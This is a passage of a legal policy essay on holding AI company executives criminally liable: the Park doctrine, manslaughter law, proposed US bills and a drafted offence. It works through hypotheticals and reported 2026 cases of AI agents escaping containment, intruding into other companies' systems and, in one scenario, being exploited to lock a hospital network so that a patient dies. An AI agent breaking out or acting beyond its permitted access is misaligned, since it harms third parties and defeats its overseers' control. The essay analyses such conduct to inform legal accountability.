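Three executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, suffered more from being excluded from federal health programmes than from their criminal sentences. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead, and the three executives, including the president and the chief lawyer, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. They received probation and community service and paid $34.5 million between them. The federal health department then excluded them from its programmes for twelve years, and a drug company can hardly employ someone who is excluded.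 In 2012 an appeal court accepted that the misdemeanour could justify exclusion but told the department to reconsider the length. An article from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, objected that the exclusion "may amount to a lifetime ban" from the industry for people whom nobody had proved to have known of any wrongdoing. AI executives don't depend on one regulator in the same way, so a misdemeanour conviction might do less harm to their careers.

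Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine. Crain found only about 100 published cases that cite *Dotterweich* on an officer's criminal liability, 20 of them since 2000. That count is a poor measure of prosecutions, because guilty pleas often produce no published opinion and, Crain says, prosecutors also use the doctrine to bargain before they charge anybody. According to Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions*, the FDA largely gave up such cases for two decades before announcing a revival in 2010.

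The agency then published criteria for choosing cases. Its staff consider the officer's position and authority, and whether the violation is serious, obvious or widespread, whether it harmed or could harm the public, and whether it fits a pattern or followed earlier warnings. They also weigh the strength of the evidence and whether the case is a good use of the agency's resources. The criteria do not bind the FDA, and a case can go ahead even if some are not met. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) argued that they were therefore "not really criteria at all". An executive cannot rely on them for protection, but they suggest that the agency looks for fault even where it does not have to prove any.

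Federal policy has since turned against these prosecutions. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (White House, 2025), which declares strict liability regulatory crimes "disfavored". Under the order, new rules with criminal penalties should specify the mental state required for each element of the offense, and any that impose strict liability must go through extra review. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), prosecutors should prioritize cases against people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the order's practical effects might be limited.

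An executive order cannot repeal the 1938 Act or overrule *Park*, and a later president can withdraw the order. Prosecutors have five years to bring most federal charges, so an executive could still face trial under the next administration for a violation in 2026. The order is a bigger obstacle to a new AI offence, at least one that an agency writes. Congress could still create one by statute.

### The argument over fairness

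Buell, a law professor at Duke University, agrees that senior managers often bear serious moral responsibility for disasters they did not personally cause, but he thinks criminal law is a bad way to enforce it. In one of his examples, Clara, the head of a car company, orders a model that costs no more than $15,000 and weighs no more than 1,500 pounds, and takes no interest in how her engineers meet those limits. They use a cheap fuel tank, and 500 people die in fires. Clara seems badly at fault, but all cars kill some people, she is allowed to sell a cheap one, and nobody can say at what price or weight her order became a crime.

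The other difficulty is that the head of a large company has to delegate nearly everything, so the duty to obey the law becomes in practice a duty to delegate properly. Buell doubts that a court could define proper delegation clearly enough to justify a serious punishment. He tolerates the existing doctrine because it is confined to misdemeanours in a few fields, but he objects to extending it to serious crimes across the economy.

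Both difficulties are real for AI, where companies take risks that nobody can yet measure well, but they are much smaller in the hospital case. Buell accepts that Clara would probably be reckless if she had built the car after someone told her the tank might be unsafe. The chief executive in the hospital case received a similar warning, although it concerned containment and did not mention a danger to life. Buell's argument mainly protects executives who received no warning.

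Buell would rather regulate the firm. He suggests more frequent inspections, companies small enough for a few people to control, and rules requiring senior managers to document that they reviewed the facts and approved the decision. As he recognises, the documentation rules would also help prosecutors, because an executive who has signed a risk assessment cannot easily claim to have known nothing about it.

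*Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (Sepinwall, 2014) defends the doctrine without turning it into a negligence offence. Sepinwall argues that companies reward chief executives, because of their role, for good results the executives did little to bring about, and that the same role can justify punishing them for the company's crimes. She would limit this to crimes that are really the company's and to executives who would get credit for its successes, and she would require the punishment to match the blame.

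Her analogy explains why people resent a chief executive who takes the credit and escapes the blame, and the founders of AI companies stand to make enormous fortunes. The argument seems strong enough to justify a fine or removal from a job, but too weak to justify a long prison sentence, because an undeserved conviction can take away a person's liberty, which is a more serious harm than the money shareholders lose to an undeserved bonus.

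In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed the Corporate Executive Accountability Act, which Congress did not pass. It would have applied to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. An executive who negligently failed to prevent the company's violation could have received up to a year in prison, or up to three years for a second offence. A violation would have counted if the company was criminally convicted of it. Some civil violations would also have counted, if they affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the country or of any state.

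That could have made the civil AI laws matter to a prosecutor. If an agent exposed the medical records of 400,000 Californians and the company settled with the state, Warren's bill could have applied to the company's chief executive. The bill would probably not have covered the hospital case, because a single patient's death would have fallen far below the threshold and the developer had committed no crime.

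Commentators also disagree about whether personal liability makes companies safer. *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus* (Hasnas, 2019) argues that extending the doctrine would probably increase corporate crime and hold back efforts to build law-abiding company cultures. Tsetis reports the opposite from his years at Nutrafol, whose supplements come under the same food and drug law as Acme's groceries. He writes that being personally responsible kept him awake at night, and that it made him look for risks that were not on any checklist and ensure that bad news reached him early. His account is weak evidence about how other executives behave, because he is one successful founder describing his own conduct.

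The liability he wants for AI leaders is also narrower than the rule he worked under. He would impose consequences on leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems. He declines to say whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. Park did none of those things, if his account is right that he passed each warning to the people responsible, but the chief executive in the hospital case ignored a written warning.

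## Testing both models on catastrophic risks and drafting an offence that fits

The hospital case is simpler than a catastrophe would probably be. One company ran the test, one person received the warning, and the agent's behaviour roughly matched the warning. Either model would be harder to use if several companies shared the blame, experts disagreed about the risk, or nobody had seen such a danger before.

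### Several companies and a criminal

Suppose the developer sells the agent instead of testing it. A software company connects it to hospital systems and gives it far more access than it needs. The developer has known for two months about a weakness in the agent's safeguards. An extortionist exploits that weakness to make the agent lock a hospital's network, and a patient dies.

The extortionist is plainly guilty, but the police may not find him. As with Grenfell, a prosecutor could not add one company's failings to the other's under the 2007 Act. If both were careless but neither fell far below what could reasonably be expected, the jury would have to acquit both. Causation is also harder to prove than in the original case because the extortionist, unlike the agent, is a person whose free choice can break the chain of causation. The prosecutor would have to argue that the safeguards existed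 to stop people like the extortionist.

The Park doctrine works better when there are many defendants, because several people can each have a "responsible share" in one violation. But it does not settle how much each company should have done, and the executives would blame one another. The developer's chief executive could not control the hospital permissions, and the software company's could not repair the model. The 1938 food and drug law addresses a similar problem. A dealer who acts in good faith and holds a supplier's signed guaranty that the goods are lawful is exempt from the criminal penalties, while a supplier who gives a false guaranty commits an offence. An AI statute could similarly have the developer certify the uses it had tested, and a company that went beyond them would do so at its own risk.

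Canada offers a more limited solution. Since 2004, its courts have been able to combine the conduct of an organisation's "representatives", including contractors, if the responsible senior officer departed markedly from the expected standard of care. That would help if the developer had hired the software company, but not if the developer had only sold it a product.

### A small chance of many deaths

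To use invented figures, suppose the warning in the original case had put the chance of the test killing 10,000 people at 1% and the chance of it harming nobody at 99%. The expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 deaths. A factory running a machine with a broken guard might have a 50% chance of killing one worker, an expected toll of half a death. By that measure the AI test is 200 times worse, yet a jury would probably be more willing to convict the factory.

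Criminal courts judge recklessness by whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, not by this multiplication. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, juries consider the nature of the risk as well as its size, and there is no minimum percentage. A surgeon may take a 50% risk of killing a patient who will otherwise die, but someone who loads one bullet into a hundred-chamber revolver and fires it at a stranger for fun has no excuse for taking a 1% risk.

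A 1% risk could therefore be substantial when thousands of lives are at stake, and the trial would turn to whether the developer was justified in taking it. The developer would cite the medicines and discoveries that AI may bring. The prosecutor should answer that the jury has to weigh only the benefit of going without the fix, which may be no more than a few weeks' lead over a competitor.

Disagreement among experts helps the defence more. If one adviser puts the chance at 5% and another at one in 100,000, the expected toll is either 500 deaths or a tenth of a death. A chief executive who sincerely believed the second adviser did not consciously disregard a substantial risk, even if that belief was foolish. English gross negligence manslaughter does not require awareness, but in *R v Rudling* (2016) the Court of Appeal said an obvious risk is one that is clear and unambiguous. A risk that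 specialists dispute hardly fits that description. In a corporate manslaughter trial, the same specialists would testify about how great the risk of death had been. If the agent killed one patient, the charge would concern that one death, and the thousands who might have died would matter mainly at sentencing.

A Park prosecution avoids the argument about odds, because the officer's guilt depends on whether the company broke a rule. Congress or a regulator still has to decide how much risk is too much, but does so in advance and for every company.

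Prosecutors may try to use executives' public statements to prove awareness. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026), says the companies' leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology".

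Executives' public warnings about AI would defeat a claim that nobody imagined it could kill, but they would prove little else, because an executive can believe that AI in general is dangerous and still believe that a particular test is safe. Using the warnings in court would also discourage executives from warning the public.

Earlier accidents are better evidence. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company whose agent broke out could say it had not known this was possible. Kajunju would treat any later intrusion as at least "knowing". This is a good argument for recklessness but not for knowledge, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that this one will.

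### The first disaster of its kind

In a third version of the case, the warning is only that the agent has started behaving in ways its builders cannot explain, and that one of them fears it could do something terrible. No agent has ever killed anyone, and no regulator has published a standard for such a test.

The convictions under both models mostly concerned familiar dangers, such as an unguarded machine or salmonella in eggs. Jurors could compare Deco-Pak with other factories. Jurors trying an AI developer without such a comparison would have trouble deciding what falls far below a reasonable standard. The developer's own safety policy might be the best substitute, but using it would give developers a reason to promise less in their policies.

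Timing is a bigger problem, because manslaughter requires a death. A prosecutor who learned of a near miss that could have killed thousands would have no manslaughter case. After a real catastrophe, the company's assets would cover only a small part of the harm, and an executive's maximum sentence would be life whether ten people or ten thousand had died. The threat of a trial also gives an executive no reason to avoid risking human extinction, since nobody would be left to prosecute. To deter executives, the law has to punish the smaller failures that come before a catastrophe.

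Park liability can do that, since Park was guilty before anyone fell ill, but only because food law already prohibited what happened in his warehouse. Legislators wrote that law with long experience of bad food, and they would have to write a rule for a new kind of danger without such experience.

### Punishing the danger itself

Many American states already have an offence, reckless endangerment, that does not require anyone to be harmed. Under the Model Penal Code's version, a person commits a misdemeanour by recklessly doing something that may put somebody in danger of death or serious injury. A prosecutor could charge the chief executive in the hospital case with it even if the patient had survived. However, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive consciously took a risk, and persuade a court used to cases about guns and cars that a badly contained AI agent is a comparable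 danger.

Federal environmental law is tougher. The Clean Water Act provides up to 15 years in prison for someone who knowingly breaks certain of its rules and knows that this puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its criminal provisions expressly define "person" to include a responsible corporate officer. The Clean Air Act has a lesser offence, punishable by up to one year in prison, for negligent releases of hazardous pollutants that endanger life. An AI statute could copy both levels, but it would have to drop the word "imminent", because an AI agent may cause harm months after it escapes.

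English law has no direct equivalent of reckless endangerment, but section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act covers much of the same conduct. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over legionella bacteria in the museum's cooling system. Exposing the public to a possible danger was enough, so the prosecution did not have to prove that any passer-by had inhaled the bacteria. A near miss at a British AI laboratory could therefore already be a crime, and a director whose neglect contributed to it could also be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years, which looks very low for a risk to thousands of people.

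### Failure to prevent

Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on the UK crime of failing to prevent fraud. A large organisation commits that crime if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In Slabe's version, the prosecutor must prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, such as testing. The company is then guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

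This would be a strong charge in the hospital case. The prosecutor would not have to prove a duty of care, a gross breach or anyone's state of mind, and the developer would have to explain why it went two months without the fix. American law has a partial precedent, since Congress has made it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. Slabe notes that this failure was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

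Slabe prefers the new offence to Diamantis's plan to treat an AI system's acts as the firm's own, partly because a prosecutor using that plan would still have to match the system's behaviour to an existing crime. If the system harmed patients in a way that no statute covers, there would be no crime to attribute to the firm. This objection is especially serious for unprecedented harm. But Diamantis's plan requires no minimum level of harm, so it might cover an intrusion that falls below Slabe's threshold.

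In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch considered convicting AI systems themselves. They found the case for it weak and suggested smaller changes, including negligence offences for careless design, testing or operation, and a designated "responsible person" for each system. Designating someone would settle whom to charge, but a company could give the role to an employee with no power to stop harm. Requiring real authority, as the Park doctrine does, would prevent that.

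Slabe's offence also has gaps. It applies to companies, so the chief executive would not get a criminal record. It requires harm, so it does not cover near misses. The defendant must also have both developed and deployed the system, so the software company that gave the agent too much access would apparently not be liable.

Its reversed burden of proof would help with concealment, though. If a written warning is the prosecution's best evidence, managers will discourage people from putting warnings in writing. But a company that has to prove its precautions needs records, and a lack of them would count against it. Voluntary disclosure is harder to protect. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions it had previously missed. A company that expected to be prosecuted for each one might search less thoroughly. A statute could address this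 by requiring companies to report incidents and reducing the penalty for those that report promptly.

### The civil alternative

Some lawyers would rather make developers pay for harm than prosecute them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares developing advanced AI to keeping wild animals, and argues that developers should pay for the damage their systems do, however careful they were. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he sees a role for criminal law but warns that it may fall short, because prosecutors usually have to show intent and lawmakers designed that test for people. He told the senators that reports on the summer's events would read like an indictment containing a confession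 if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

Congress is considering several civil liability bills. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue developers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue.

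Strict civil liability handles disputed odds better than either criminal model, because nobody has to prove what an executive believed and insurers have a reason to estimate the risk. Weil has also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, since no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. But a civil claim needs a willing claimant. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe thinks was rational for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Shareholders also pay most of the damages, so civil liability puts less personal pressure on executives. Civil and criminal law can operate together, as they do for dangerous factories.

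### Naming the executive

Several Australian states have made company officers liable for workplace manslaughter, which the UK Parliament declined to do in 2007. Slabe, who led the introduction of such offences as a policy adviser, says officers face up to 25 years in prison where negligence causes a death. In Victoria, the negligence must be a great departure from reasonable care and involve a high risk of death or serious injury, so the chief executive in the hospital case could make many of the same arguments there as in England. The first company convicted in Victoria was a small stonemasonry business whose director was driving the forklift that killed a worker. This is similar to the British record, though a single case is weak evidence of a pattern.

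US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes the bill as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The standard for operators is higher and involves knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

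"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it would largely remove the difficulty over intent that Ohm described. The developer in the hospital case would struggle to deny either part of the test. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, but the bill places liability on operators and developers. A prosecutor would probably still have to prove the chief executive's own part in the offence, unless courts extended the Park doctrine to hacking. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that helped somebody make a biological weapon. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson it was unclear whether amending the hacking law would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

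The bill would also let state attorneys general prosecute, which raises the risk of selective prosecution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed intrusions by their agents, so a politically ambitious prosecutor could choose which of them to pursue. Selective prosecution is very hard to prove under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), because the defendant must show both that prosecutors spared others in the same position and that they had a discriminatory purpose. Published charging criteria would offer some protection if they were binding, unlike the FDA's.

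The House of Lords tried to make executives liable for a different danger. In March 2026 peers passed amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. For adult users, this was content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For children, it also included material such as encouragement of suicide. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) gives the maximum prison sentence as five years. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones described the offences as strict and said they would make senior technology executives personally liable.

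The government preferred a power to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that on 16 April peers voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the amendments, so the offences did not become law. They would not have covered the hospital case, because its harm came from an attack on a network, not from anything a chatbot told a user.

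### Banning the system

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would make superintelligence itself unlawful. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution.

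The bill is the most direct response to an unprecedented catastrophe because a prosecutor would not have to wait for a death or prove how likely one was. It also has the most serious problem of definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already automate such research. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

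The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors can identify and weigh plutonium, but researchers may discover what a model can do only after training it. A scientist could face prosecution for studying a dangerous trait in order to remove it. Twenty years is too long a sentence for crossing a boundary that experts cannot locate. A licensing rule tied to measured capabilities, with prison for people who knowingly evade it, would be fairer and do less damage to research.

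Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass, although employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to AI that designs and builds better AI. Both the Sanders–Casar and Hawley–Murphy bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

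### Putting an offence together

The proposals differ most in what sets off liability and in how much a company's precautions matter.

| Offence | Defendant | Fault | Trigger | Role of precautions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment (Model Penal Code) | Any person | Recklessness | Danger of death or serious injury | Evidence on whether the risk was justified | Misdemeanour |
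| Slabe's failure to prevent | Company that developed and deployed the system | None for the prosecutor to prove | Harm above a threshold | Company must prove they were reasonable | Left open |
| Workplace manslaughter (Victoria) | Employers and officers | Serious negligence | Death | Evidence on negligence | 25 years for an officer |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers | Negligence for developers, more for operators | Hacking by an agent | Developer liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards | Criminal and civil penalties |
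| Sanders–Casar bill | Any person or company | Recklessness is enough | Work on a banned system | Do not make a banned system lawful | 20 years, or "corporate death penalty" |
| Lords amendments (rejected) | Developers, suppliers and senior executives | Strict | Prohibited chatbot content | Company must assess and address risks before release | Five years |

A better offence would combine several of these. A company would commit it by testing, releasing or connecting a highly capable AI system without reasonable precautions against mass death or attacks on essential services, whether or not harm followed. The company would have to prove that it took those precautions, as in Slabe's proposal. An officer who had authority to stop the activity and negligently failed to do so would face a fine and a ban from running an AI company. Only officers who knew of a serious danger and consciously let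 the work continue could go to prison, and the prosecutor would have to prove that they knew.

The chief executive in the hospital case could face the more serious charge even if the patient had recovered. When several companies contributed, each would be judged on its own precautions, so the software company could not avoid liability by blaming the model. Limiting the offence to highly capable systems would exclude most university research, and testing a model with its safeguards off would remain lawful if the developer had contained it properly.

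The hardest case would still be a danger that nobody had seen before, because a court cannot easily say which precautions were reasonable. The statute could instead require a procedure, such as having a named senior officer make a written decision within 14 days of any serious safety warning and send a copy to the regulator. A chief executive who left a warning unanswered for two months would have broken that rule, whatever experts later said about the likelihood of harm.
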